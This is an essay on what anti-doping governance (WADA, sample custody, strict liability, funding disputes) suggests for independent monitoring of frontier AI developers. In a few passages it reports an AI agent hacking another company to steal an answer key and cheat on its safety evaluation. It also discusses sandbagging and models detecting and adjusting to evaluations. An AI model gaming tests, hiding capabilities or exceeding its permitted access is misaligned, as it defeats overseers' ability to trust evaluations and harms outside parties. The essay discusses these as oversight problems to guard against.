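# Lessons from anti-doping agencies for independent monitoring of frontier AI developers

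## How anti-doping is organised, and who monitors AI developers

Anti-doping is the effort to keep banned drugs and methods out of sport by testing athletes and punishing those who use them. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a foundation under Swiss private law with its main office in Montreal, writes the common rules and checks that others apply them. Sports federations, national agencies and event organisers do most of the testing. For about 25 years, these bodies have dealt with competitors who can win medals and money by deceiving them.

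Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outside bodies have begun to test their models and examine their safety practices, mostly on terms that each company negotiates for itself. Governments are still deciding how much of this checking to require and who should do it. The long history of anti-doping shows what goes wrong when monitors depend on those they monitor. Because athletes differ from software companies, any lesson for AI developers is an inference.

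### Why sport set up WADA

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) began testing athletes in 1967, after the deaths of two cyclists, Knut Enemark Jensen at the 1960 Olympics and Tom Simpson in the 1967 Tour de France. *The International Legal Framework for Fighting Doping in Sport* (Pavot, 2025) reports that each federation kept its own rules, some states ran organised doping programmes during the Cold War, and sports bodies often acted more to protect their image than their athletes. Ben Johnson's positive test at the 1988 Seoul Olympics, after he won the 100 metres, drew wide attention to doping, but the same organisations remained in charge of dealing with it.

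The change came ten years later, after customs and police exposed doping that the sport's own testing had missed. In July 1998, days before the Tour de France, French customs officers stopped a car belonging to the Festina cycling team and found a large stock of drugs, including erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells. Laboratories had no approved test for EPO at the time, so riders could use it and still pass their drug tests.

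Under pressure from governments and the press, the IOC called a world conference in Lausanne in early 1999, and WADA was founded that November. The US Senate Commerce Committee describes WADA as an IOC initiative supported by governments, and the two sides have shared its board and costs equally. Lawyers call such a body a public-private hybrid. Walsh, McDermott and Bloodworth ask how far that status obliges WADA to act in the public interest, a duty that a purely private club would not have.

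WADA is a private foundation, so its rulebook, the World Anti-Doping Code (the Code), cannot bind states. In 2005 governments therefore adopted a UNESCO convention that commits them to put the Code into effect in their own countries, and 192 states have joined. The convention's weakness, according to Pavot, is that states report on their own measures every two years and UNESCO has no sanction for those that don't meet their commitments.

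Opinions differ on how well this has worked. The academic history *The World Anti-Doping Agency* recounts how the agency met early scepticism but quickly gained broad trust among sports organisations and governments. Pavot describes a more fragile system, which some athletes find too severe and others too lenient. Both accounts can be right, since governments may trust the agency to write rules even if athletes who give samples are dissatisfied with it.

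### Who does what in sport

WADA drafts the Code, accredits laboratories and monitors the signatories, which are the federations, national agencies and other organisations that have accepted the Code and can be found non-compliant with it. International standards on matters such as laboratory work and data protection accompany the Code, and together they run to thousands of pages. WADA has revised the Code three times. The next version takes effect on 1 January 2027. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said in Euronews' *WADA prepares for new anti-doping code to take effect* (2026) that more than 60 countries had not finished preparing for it by early December 2026.

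International federations, such as World Athletics, are responsible for testing the leading athletes in their sport. National anti-doping organisations (national agencies, for short) test athletes in their country and make the initial ruling in their cases. Some are private non-profits and others are public authorities; Pavot traces the difference to common-law and civil-law traditions. Since 2018 the International Testing Agency has also run testing for federations and the IOC, so that they avoid the conflict of interest of testing their own stars. About 30 accredited laboratories analyse the samples.

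Appeals go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne, which the IOC created in 1984 to settle disputes quickly and discreetly. The Code later gave CAS a near-monopoly on doping appeals. An athlete who loses there can appeal to Switzerland's federal court, but it reviews CAS awards only on narrow grounds.

### One urine sample, from selection to appeal

The Code and its standards set a fixed sequence of steps for handling every sample, and much of the later discussion of evidence and evasion depends on those steps.

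To plan its testing, a national anti-doping agency, for example, assesses which sports in its country carry the highest risk of doping, which drugs would help in them and at what point in the season, and allocates its tests accordingly. It then selects athletes at random, by finishing position or because something about them looks suspicious. The selection is sensitive because whoever makes it can also spare an athlete from testing. The dispute-resolution service Sport Resolutions reported that a WADA committee has advised that the host country's agency should take no part in selecting athletes at major events.

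A doping control officer finds the athlete without warning and keeps the athlete in sight from then on. The athlete chooses one of several sealed collection cups and urinates in front of a witness of the same sex, who must be able to see the urine leave the body because people have used false bladders and other people's urine. The officer needs at least 90 millilitres. The athlete picks a sealed kit, pours the urine into two bottles, A and B, and closes them. The bottles lock so that nobody should be able to open them without leaving a trace. The athlete lists recent medicines on a form, notes any complaint and signs.

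Both bottles carry a code number. The agency receives the form linking this number to the athlete's name, while the laboratory receives only the number and a few details, such as the athlete's sex and sport. So an analyst who wanted to protect a particular athlete would first have to find out which sample was theirs.

The laboratory opens bottle A and screens it for a long list of substances. If the screen suggests that one is present, staff take a fresh portion from the same bottle and run a more specific test to confirm it. Bottle B stays sealed in the freezer. The laboratory then enters the result in WADA's database, ADAMS, where both WADA and the agency in charge of the case can see it. This means the agency can't hide a positive test from WADA.

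A positive test does not by itself prove a violation. The agency first checks whether the athlete has a medical exemption for the drug and whether a lapse in collection or analysis could have caused the result. It then notifies the athlete, who can ask the laboratory to open and test bottle B and can attend or send a representative. If bottle B does not confirm the result from bottle A, the case based on that test normally fails. If it does, the agency brings a charge, and the athlete either accepts the penalty or goes before a hearing panel.

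An international-level athlete appeals the panel's decision directly to CAS. National-level athletes usually appeal first to a body in their own country. WADA can also appeal, including against a decision not to bring a case. The authorities can store even a negative sample for up to ten years and analyse it again when methods improve.

### Who checks frontier developers

AI has no counterpart to WADA. In December 2026, the outside monitors of frontier developers are a small group of non-profits and specialist firms, two government institutes and, in Europe, a regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of the field and argues for much more outside checking. Several of its authors work for the evaluators it describes, so they have an interest in the conclusion but are also in a position to know the working conditions.

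The best-known non-profits are METR, which focuses on what AI systems can do on their own over long tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. SecureBio and Irregular cover narrower risks, mainly biological weapons and computer security. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have both tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and is the only one of these bodies that can fine a developer.

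Outside tests of AI models work quite differently from urine tests in sport. The developer decides whether to let an evaluator in, which model to show and for how long. Brundage and colleagues report that early access rarely came more than a few weeks before launch, and that evaluators often had only days. Evaluators usually sent questions to the model through an interface that the developer ran. They had limited means of telling whether the model had changed partway through, much like a laboratory that receives urine samples in unsealed bottles. A confidential contract determined what they could publish. The results most often appeared in the developer's own report on the model, sometimes without the evaluator's name.

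That picture dates from January 2026 and has since begun to change. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but also reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) finds that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes political criticism of some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

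| Task | Sport | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | WADA, in the Code | Each developer, in its own safety framework; lawmakers in some places |
| Choose what to test | Federation, national agency or event organiser | Mostly the developer |
| Run the test | Collection officers and an accredited laboratory | The developer's staff; outside evaluators and government institutes |
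| See the result | The body in charge of the case, and WADA | The developer and the evaluator; others if the contract allows |
| Decide on a breach | National agency or federation, through a hearing panel | The developer, for its own rules; a regulator or court, where a law applies |
| Hear an appeal | CAS | Courts, where a law applies |
| Check the checkers | WADA | No body with that general task |

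A safety framework, listed in the table's first row, is a developer's published account of the risks it measures and what it will do at each level of risk.

### The White House Accord

The United States, where most of these companies have their headquarters, has changed its approach several times. Joe Biden's 2023 order required developers to share safety test results with the government, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable a newly released model, Fable 5, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). In August the leading companies met officials at the White House to clarify the rules for frontier models, which the government has not made public (Nolan,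 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The anti-doping Code, by contrast, is public, though athletes complain that it is hard to understand.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is the closest thing so far to a common American scheme. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. It contained four commitments but no dates. The dates came on 3 December, after the signatories met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

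By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for the controls. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

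Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. Each company hires its own auditor and uses its own internal standards, so there is little reason to expect the six companies to arrive at the same text. This arrangement is closer to sport before 1999, when each federation had its own rules and was responsible for its own testing. The Accord may still be a first step, as the IOC's early controls were, but WADA came three decades after those controls.

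### Why compare the two, and what else people compare

The case for comparing athletes with AI developers rests on incentives, since both compete for a few places at the top. A runner who dopes undetected gains on clean rivals, and a developer that distorts a safety test saves time that its rivals spend. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes the temptation to rig a test so that a model looks better, and the temptation to avoid regulation by understating what the model can do, known as sandbagging. These temptations give developers a motive, but they do not prove that any particular company has acted on it.

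The people and organisations being monitored hold much of the evidence. An athlete knows what she took and when, and in the Russian doping case people working for the state had access to the laboratory. Developers hold the models, training records and logs. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators "rarely — if ever" saw training data or the inner workings of a model.

In both fields, monitoring also depends partly on money from those being monitored. Sport supplies half of WADA's budget. AI safety claims rest on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Several American bills would have the state license private verifiers, but the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that developers would typically still choose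 and pay them.

The comparison between anti-doping and AI monitoring has limits. Anti-doping laboratories analyse more than 200,000 samples a year from a very large population, but there are only a few frontier developers, so reasoning about random selection will not carry over directly. A capable model might also behave differently because it is being examined, which a urine sample cannot do. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) raises the prospect of a system that recognises an evaluation and adjusts to it, and compares this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Evasion in AI could therefore come from the developer, the model, or both, whereas sport has dealt only with evasion by people.

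Most writers on AI oversight have taken their models from fields other than anti-doping. For international oversight, the favourite model is nuclear inspection. The Institute for Law and AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies under seven institutional models, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) names the International Atomic Energy Agency among the most common examples where the aim is enforcement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) draws instead on bodies that check whether countries apply agreed rules, including the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, and the International Civil Aviation Organization. WADA does quite similar work when it supervises its signatories.

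In the United States, proposals for monitoring AI developers draw on the oversight of regulated industries. Dean Ball favours private verifiers licensed by the government, and likens them to bank supervision. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), Anthropic has proposed testing in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration. The idea with the most political momentum is industry self-regulation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for such a body in July 2026. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

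Brundage and colleagues prefer to draw ideas from financial audit, but they acknowledge its main defect, a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. An ordinary audit offers reasonable assurance about accounts that the company has prepared, and the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed how much a determined client can hide from its auditors. Aviation oversight has a similar weakness. The regulator trusted Boeing, which came to certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, and that arrangement failed under commercial pressure.

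Anti-doping assumes that some athletes, and sometimes the officials around them, are trying to cheat. That is why a witness watches the athlete give a urine sample, and why the sample is split between two bottles and labelled with a code. Other fields have had scandals too, but sport has spent decades patching the same system as people keep looking for weaknesses in it. That history, including its many failures, is useful to anyone who worries that an AI developer might one day deliberately mislead its monitors.

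No published work seems to have drawn on anti-doping for AI at any length. Casini (2009), in *Global Hybrid Public-Private Bodies*, asked whether WADA could serve as a model for global governance in general. Thomas comes close to the AI comparison when he lists horse racing among the American industries with a supervised self-regulator, but he says nothing more about it. That regulator, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, runs the sport's national anti-doping programme under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission. Congress has thus already assigned the drug testing of racehorses to the kind of body that Hassabis and Bessent have in mind for AI.

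## Define the breach and who answers for it

An anti-doping agency usually has to show only that an athlete's sample contained a substance on a published list. It does not have to show that the athlete meant to cheat or performed better as a result. AI monitors have no such list, and it is less obvious than in sport who should answer for a breach.

### How sport makes a breach checkable

WADA revises its list of banned substances and methods at least once a year, after inviting comments from signatories and governments. It published the 2026 list on 24 September 2025, which gave athletes until 1 January to check their medicines, according to UK Anti-Doping's *The 2026 Prohibited List*. *Three big Prohibited List changes for 2026*, the Sport Integrity Commission's guide for New Zealand athletes, describes the biggest change as a ban on inhaling carbon monoxide except for diagnosis.

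The *World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) allows the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) to add a substance to its banned list if it meets two of three conditions: it may improve performance, it may endanger the athlete's health, or its use violates the "spirit of sport". WADA can also list a substance solely because it can hide other drugs. Athletes cannot challenge the listing, even by arguing that the substance does nothing for performance. A hearing therefore considers whether the substance was present, not whether WADA was right to ban it.

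Athletes are also strictly liable, so they answer for any banned substance in their bodies whether or not they meant to take it. For most substances, any reported quantity is enough for a violation. The rule is harsh, but an agency can test urine far more easily than it can find out what an athlete knew.

Athletes who need a banned drug as medicine apply to their national agency for an exemption, or to their federation if they compete at international level. WADA can review and reverse the decision. If the body in charge doesn't answer within a reasonable time, that counts as a refusal under the Code, and the athlete can appeal it.

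Fault matters mainly when the panel sets the penalty. For an anabolic steroid, the ban starts at four years. It falls to two if the athlete shows how the drug got into the body and that the violation was not intentional. "Intentional" includes knowingly taking a significant risk. For drugs that people often take for ordinary reasons, such as the stimulants in some cold medicines, the ban starts at two years and rises to four only if the agency proves intent. Contamination, a defence made notorious by the Chinese swimmers' case, can also shorten a ban. An athlete who proves they had no fault at all gets no ban, but in an individual sport still loses the result from the competition where the test took place.

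### Athletes and signatories break different rules

A national agency can also break the rules, for instance by neglecting its testing plan or giving WADA incomplete information. The Code handles this separately from any athlete's case. WADA first asks the agency to correct the problem. If the agency doesn't, WADA sends a formal notice of non-compliance, and if the agency disputes the notice, CAS decides. Signatories, like athletes, are liable without proof of fault.

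An agency's failings do not normally excuse the athlete. If an agency breaks the data protection standard, WADA may start compliance proceedings, but the athlete's positive test stands. However, if a lapse such as mishandling the sample could have caused the positive test, the agency must show that the lapse did not cause it.

This separation is useful for AI because a monitor should be able to record both that a model is safe and that its developer tested it badly. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds a distinction between "compliance" (whether a developer follows its own safety framework) and "adequacy" (whether that framework is good enough). Sport needs this distinction less because athletes don't write the list of what is prohibited.

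### A developer is athlete and agency at once

A developer can be compared to an athlete, but it also resembles a national anti-doping agency that owns its laboratory, because it chooses which of its models to test, runs most of the tests and sees the results first.

| In sport | Nearest equivalent in AI | What might carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete | The developer, as a competitor | A duty to accept tests, and responsibility without proof of intent |
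| National agency | The developer's managers and safety staff, when they decide what to test | Separation from people who gain by the result |
| Accredited laboratory | The developer's evaluation team and its systems | Outside checks on methods and records |
| Urine sample | The model, or a checkpoint (a copy saved at one point in training) | Proof that the tested copy is the one in use |
| WADA | Nobody yet | Authority to check the checkers |

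*World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), a Court of Arbitration for Sport award, summarises what an investigator found at the Moscow laboratory, the only accredited one in Russia. When a first screen suggested a banned drug, a go-between gave the bottle number to RUSADA and got the athlete's name back. The name went to the deputy sports minister, who ordered the laboratory either to "save" the athlete or to "quarantine" the sample. The laboratory reported the saved athletes' samples as negative, so collecting more samples would not have helped.

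AI developers are like both the athlete and the laboratory in anti-doping, because they test their own models. A monitor that suspects a breach therefore has to do more than order further tests. It has to examine the testing itself, including the plan, the raw logs and who could change a result before it left the company. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort such checks into those on the model, those on the surrounding systems (such as access controls and monitoring) and those on the company's decision-making. They found that outside checks mostly covered particular capabilities and safeguards, with little evidence that anyone outside examined whether companies complied with their own frameworks.

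Under the Code, nobody may help run a national anti-doping agency while also helping to run a national sports body or the government department responsible for sport. A developer's safety team would fail an equivalent test because its members work for the company that sells the model. A monitor should therefore treat the team's results as evidence from an interested party, even though they may well be right and the team knows the systems better than any outsider.

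The developer has to answer for the model, because the model has no money to pay a fine and no career to lose.

### What should count as a breach

A dangerous capability should not be a breach in itself. An athlete can do without steroids, but a developer that trains a model to write good software will probably also get one that can find security holes, a skill that people who defend computer systems want too. Safety frameworks generally treat such a capability as a trigger for extra safeguards. Penalising it would also be perverse, because the developers that tested most thoroughly would find more dangerous capabilities and so face more penalties.

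Under WADA's monitoring programme, laboratories report how often they find certain substances that are not banned, and a finding is not a violation. An AI rule could similarly impose no penalty for reporting a capability, but a substantial one for concealing it.

The remaining option is to define the breach by the developer's conduct. The best-established candidate is a developer breaking its own safety framework, because that is already unlawful in California. The state's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces.

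Misreporting test results most closely resembles what anti-doping calls tampering, which includes falsifying documents and requires intent. For AI, it would probably be better to count any materially wrong report as a breach and let intent affect the penalty, because an outsider will rarely be able to show who in a large company knew what. A developer that found its own mistake and corrected it quickly would then face a small penalty, if any.

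The third breach is refusing access. An athlete who refuses a test without a compelling reason normally gets four years, the same as for using a steroid, since otherwise every doped athlete would refuse. Under the Code, three missed tests or failures to file whereabouts within twelve months also count as a violation. The AI equivalent might be a developer that, several times in a year, gives an evaluator access late or to the wrong version of a model. A developer can only breach such a rule if it has a duty to give somebody access in the first place, and SB 53 imposes no such duty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the law's main duties as publishing frameworks and transparency reports, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

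### Three cases

**The model is dangerous, but its safeguards hold.** This is not a breach under the definitions above, provided that the developer reported the capability and applied the safeguards its framework required. The developer is like an athlete with a medical exemption, except that it granted the exemption to itself.

A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows why that matters. The model reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it published with the model, which said the safeguards applied only when high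 cyber risk was combined with another capability.

OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant. But by the day of release it had written the rule, interpreted it and decided that it had complied. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little. He described its demands to Fortune as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". A rule modelled on sport's would require an outside body to approve the safeguards before release, and would treat no reply from that body as a refusal. Treating no reply as a refusal might be too slow for an industry that releases models every few months, but outside approval seems necessary.

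**The model does something its developer did not intend.** In July 2026 an OpenAI agent spent several days hacking into another AI company, Hugging Face. According to a letter from state attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), the agent was trying to steal an answer key so that it could cheat on its own safety evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. SB 53 did not require it to, because the intrusion fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

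None of the three proposed breaches clearly covers this. OpenAI did not refuse anyone access or hide the event, and whether it broke its framework depends on the framework's wording. So the list needs a fourth entry, for unauthorised actions by a model against outsiders.

Strict liability suits that entry. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the attorneys general argue that OpenAI failed to test and deploy its technology responsibly. OpenAI holds most of the evidence for or against that claim of fault. If the intrusion itself were the breach, the state would only have to prove that it happened, and the quality of the safeguards would affect the penalty. An athlete whose coach spikes her drink still commits a violation, on the reasoning that she chose whom to trust with it. A developer chooses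 the training, tools and test environment, and has much more control over them than an athlete has over a coach.

The objection is that companies would stop disclosing incidents if every disclosure amounted to a confession. Under anti-doping rules, an athlete who admits a violation before any notice of a test, when there is no other reliable evidence of it, can have the ban cut by up to half. It is unclear whether a reduction of that size would persuade a company to disclose if it also faced lawsuits.

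**The developer loosens its framework just before a release.** A compliance check would find nothing wrong, because the model meets the rules in force on the day. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. As worded, a company could change its framework, release the model and publish its justification three weeks later. The law also does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted.

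The problem is mostly timing, and sport's three-month notice period suggests a fix. A developer could tighten its framework at once but would have to announce any loosening well in advance, and a model released in the meantime would have to meet the older version. ARI goes further, proposing that a regulator set minimum standards whose level of protection could never fall from one cycle to the next. That would also address gradual weakening, which a notice period only slows.

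### Where the comparison weakens

Anti-doping covers many thousands of athletes, whereas ARI's plan is meant for "a handful" of developers. It would apply to companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in a year, though ARI expects the computing threshold to become less useful as training methods become more efficient. With so few companies, a monitor can keep examiners at every one instead of choosing whom to test. But anonymity is nearly impossible. WADA can publish how many cyclists used a monitored painkiller without identifying any of them, but readers would soon work out which developer had reported a model that was good at designing pathogens. Excluding a developer is also more disruptive than excluding an athlete, because a race can go ahead without its champion but millions of customers could lose a service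 they use.

The victims differ as well. Doping mainly cheats other athletes, who accepted the same rules when they entered, whereas Hugging Face had agreed to no rules about how OpenAI tested its agents. Sports authorities can reanalyse a stored sample years later and give the medal to the runner-up, but nobody can reverse a data theft like that, let alone a biological attack. More of the checking therefore has to happen before release, and people outside the industry need some way to complain and claim compensation.

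AI also lacks agreed standards, but the standards in sport are disputed too. In *Current anti-doping policy*, Kayser, Mauron and Miah (2007) challenged the reasons for the banned list. They argued that fairness is a weak ground for it when some athletes are born with great advantages, such as a Finnish Olympic skier whose family carried a mutation that raised haemoglobin levels. They also thought it inconsistent to ban doping for health reasons while accepting boxing, and preferred to allow doping under medical supervision. The list works despite such objections because signatories have given WADA the final say on what it includes. AI monitoring could likewise start before everyone agrees on which capabilities are too dangerous, as long as somebody has the authority to decide.

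Measurement is a more serious problem. A laboratory can usually tell whether a steroid is present, but Gomez and colleagues describe AI standards and evaluation methods as still "nascent". They also put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly list would soon be out of date. WADA handles a milder form of this problem by updating some rules more often than others. It overhauls the Code about every six years, according to Sport Integrity Australia, revises the list annually, and can put technical requirements for laboratories into force on the day it publishes them. For AI, legislation could set the duties to report honestly and give testers access, and a document that a regulator can change within weeks could set the capability thresholds.

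AI monitors have an advantage over anti-doping agencies because they can repeat their tests. A urine sample runs out, so anti-doping rules presume that accredited laboratories did their work properly unless the athlete shows otherwise. A monitor that holds a copy of a model can run the same test repeatedly, or give the copy to a second monitor who doubts the first. That should make disputes about a result easier to settle, provided everyone can establish that the copy matches the released version and ran with the same tools. Unlike a positive urine test, however, the results go out of date. Gomez and colleagues rate tests of the model as the kind of assurance that decays fastest, because people keep finding new ways to get round its safeguards.

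Governments care who wins in both fields, as the deputy minister's orders in Moscow showed, but the stakes in AI are higher. Gomez and colleagues cite evidence that the United States and China treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security and expect to manage the risks afterwards instead of restricting development in advance. The Code offers only weak protection against governments with a stake in the outcome. It lists things they "should" do, such as respecting the independence of their national agency and laboratory, but these are "simply 'expectations'", according to its commentary.

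ARI would have the US government set the standards and judge for itself whether a framework is adequate. Such a regulator could compel a developer in ways that WADA has never been able to compel a state. But no higher body could intervene if the US government decided that an American company had to win. A law could require the regulator to share its findings simultaneously with a second body, perhaps an allied country's institute, much as sport uses a shared database of results. A government that regards its models as strategic assets may not agree to that.

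## Set up and pay for the monitor

Whoever pays for a monitor gains some influence over it. WADA's founders tried to limit that influence by splitting the costs and board seats equally between sport and governments. This arrangement has sustained the agency since 1999, but the country that owes the largest dues has stopped paying them, and critics say the organisations WADA checks still influence its decisions. Both problems would probably be worse for an AI monitor, because it would have only a few developers to check and might depend on those same developers for funding.

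### Who pays for WADA and who runs it

The equal split applies to both WADA's foundation board and its smaller executive committee, which meets more often (Pells 2026, *The World Anti-Doping Agency wants to ban Trump and U.S. government officials*). The IOC pays sport's share of the budget, and more than 180 countries divide the rest (KSL, *Squabble grows as US government holds back 2024 funding*).

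For 2026 the United States owed WADA almost $4 million in dues, while Botswana and Benin owed $1,365 each, according to Mile. A Minute.'s *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). The Olympic movement matches what governments contribute, so WADA could lose two dollars for every dollar a government withholds.

Critics first object to who directs WADA. The IOC and the federations hold half the seats on its governing bodies, even though they are among the signatories it checks. Governments have a similar conflict, because many of them fund or run the national agencies that WADA checks. In *Testimony of Dr. Rahul Gupta*, Gupta (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that WADA's leaders were too close to the IOC and the federations, and that its athletes' committee had little influence. Gupta is a party to the dispute. He ran the White House drug policy office, represented the Americas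 on WADA's executive committee and decided to withhold the American dues.

WADA has responded to such complaints with reforms that it began in 2018. The president and vice-president are now supposed to be independent of both sides, and the executive committee has some independent members. "Independent" has a fairly narrow meaning here, since Witold Bańka was Poland's sports minister until shortly before he became WADA's president in 2020.

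Independent members can settle a vote when sport and governments disagree. They help less when both sides would rather avoid a scandal, and they can act only on what managers tell them. Gupta said the executive committee found out from The New York Times that WADA had accepted China's explanation for the positive tests of 23 swimmers. An AI monitor's independent directors would therefore need the right to see every case file, including files on cases staff dropped.

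### Capture, leverage and national bias

Complaints about WADA often mix up different kinds of influence, which need different remedies.

Capture by the monitored means that the organisations under inspection shape what the monitor looks for or reports. The obvious remedy is to take away their seats and votes. Leverage by a funder means that the funder uses its money to get something from the monitor. The funder may not be under inspection, and its demand may be sensible. Spreading the cost over more payers or fixing the payments by law reduces this leverage. National bias means that officials favour their own country's competitors, which can happen without any pressure or payment. The usual remedy is to keep officials away from cases involving their compatriots.

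A developer that pays for its own safety test can use the money to capture the tester or as leverage over it. A US government institute that tests an American model might be free of commercial pressure but still want the model to beat its Chinese rivals.

### The American dues

The United States missed the 31 December deadline to pay its $3.6 million in WADA dues for 2024. It has paid nothing since, and by November 2026 it owed $11.4 million for three years. The immediate cause was the Chinese swimmers' case, but KSL traces the dispute to the first Trump administration, which was unhappy with WADA's handling of Russian doping. A government study concluded in 2020 that Americans were not getting their money's worth, and Congress then gave the White House drug policy office discretion to withhold payment. Gupta held back part of the dues in 2022 before paying. Joe Biden's administration withheld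 the 2024 payment, and Donald Trump's continued to withhold the dues, with support from both parties in Congress.

Gupta had offered to pay if WADA met six conditions. Some would have improved any monitor, such as an independent audit of how WADA carries out its duties under the Code, and a rule that managers consult the executive committee before making decisions likely to cause legal or reputational harm. Others served the United States more directly, by requiring WADA to drop litigation affecting the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), suspend its plans to penalise governments that don't pay, and ensure that the United States kept the Americas' seat on the committee. In his testimony Gupta went further and asked for a permanent American seat. A funder can thus use the same letter to press for reform and to strengthen its own position, and the monitor will find it hard to accept either set of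 conditions without seeming to accept the other.

WADA refused to make dues conditional on reforms. Under its statutes, countries that don't pay their dues can't sit on its governing bodies, so the United States lost its executive committee seat in January 2025. According to Gupta, the region elected the United States again that April, but WADA would not seat the U.S. representative.

In February 2026 Congress wrote the demand for an audit into a spending act. The act set aside $3.7 million for WADA but withheld it until outside experts and auditors showed that WADA's governing bodies "are operating consistent with their duties". *US Tensions With WADA Continue Against an Olympic Backdrop* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, reproduces this condition but overstates its effect by describing the law as permanently stopping payment, since a satisfactory audit would release the money.

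WADA replied that governments had agreed at its founding to pay dues unconditionally, and that there would be "chaos" if every government set conditions. It also said it already had plenty of auditing. eNCA's *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues* lists an annual audit of the accounts by PwC, a risk and audit committee formed in 2022, an internal auditor engaged in 2025 and outside accreditation of its compliance monitoring. Bańka told the Associated Press he knew of no other international organisation with such strong auditing.

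WADA has the better argument about whether a government should set terms for its dues, because if the United States can, so can a government whose own athletes are under investigation. But the audits WADA lists don't meet the American request. PwC can confirm that WADA spent its money as the accounts show without examining whether WADA should have appealed a particular case. An AI monitor's founding rules could require a regular outside audit of its decisions, so that no funder has to withhold money to get one. The auditor would be appointed by somebody who neither funds the monitor nor answers to it.

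Front Office Sports' *U.S. Government Didn't Pay 2024 Dues to World Anti-Doping Agency* reports that when the IOC awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Utah, it added a clause that lets it end the contract if the "supreme authority" of WADA is not respected. The IOC has a legitimate interest in every host following the same rules. But the IOC, which WADA checks and which pays half of WADA's bills, was protecting WADA from another of its funders, and that does little to answer Gupta's complaint about closeness.

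### Making funders pay

Since 2020, WADA has also discussed barring officials of non-paying governments from major sports events. The executive committee rejected the idea in 2024, when Gupta led the opposition, and a version without fines came back in March 2026. In Newswav's *How much will Donald Trump's government need to pay WADA*, a WADA spokesman said athletes would be the ones to suffer if WADA's funding fell. WADA also said the rule would not apply retroactively, so the 2026 World Cup and the Games in Los Angeles and Utah would be exempt, but Pells notes that the draft obtained by the Associated Press did not include that limit. The committee postponed the decision, according to Field Level Media's *WADA delays decision on banning national leaders from sporting events* (2026).

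The proposal is a poor model for AI. Probably no one would stop an American president from entering a stadium in Los Angeles. The proposal would also penalize countries that miss payments for reasons other than protest. One analysis that Pells cites found that only 49% of African countries had paid their dues for 2025, and Russia says that sanctions and banking restrictions have blocked its payments. If developers have to fund an AI monitor, the state should collect the levy as an ordinary legal debt, so that the monitor does not have to punish a company for not paying while trying to judge its models impartially.

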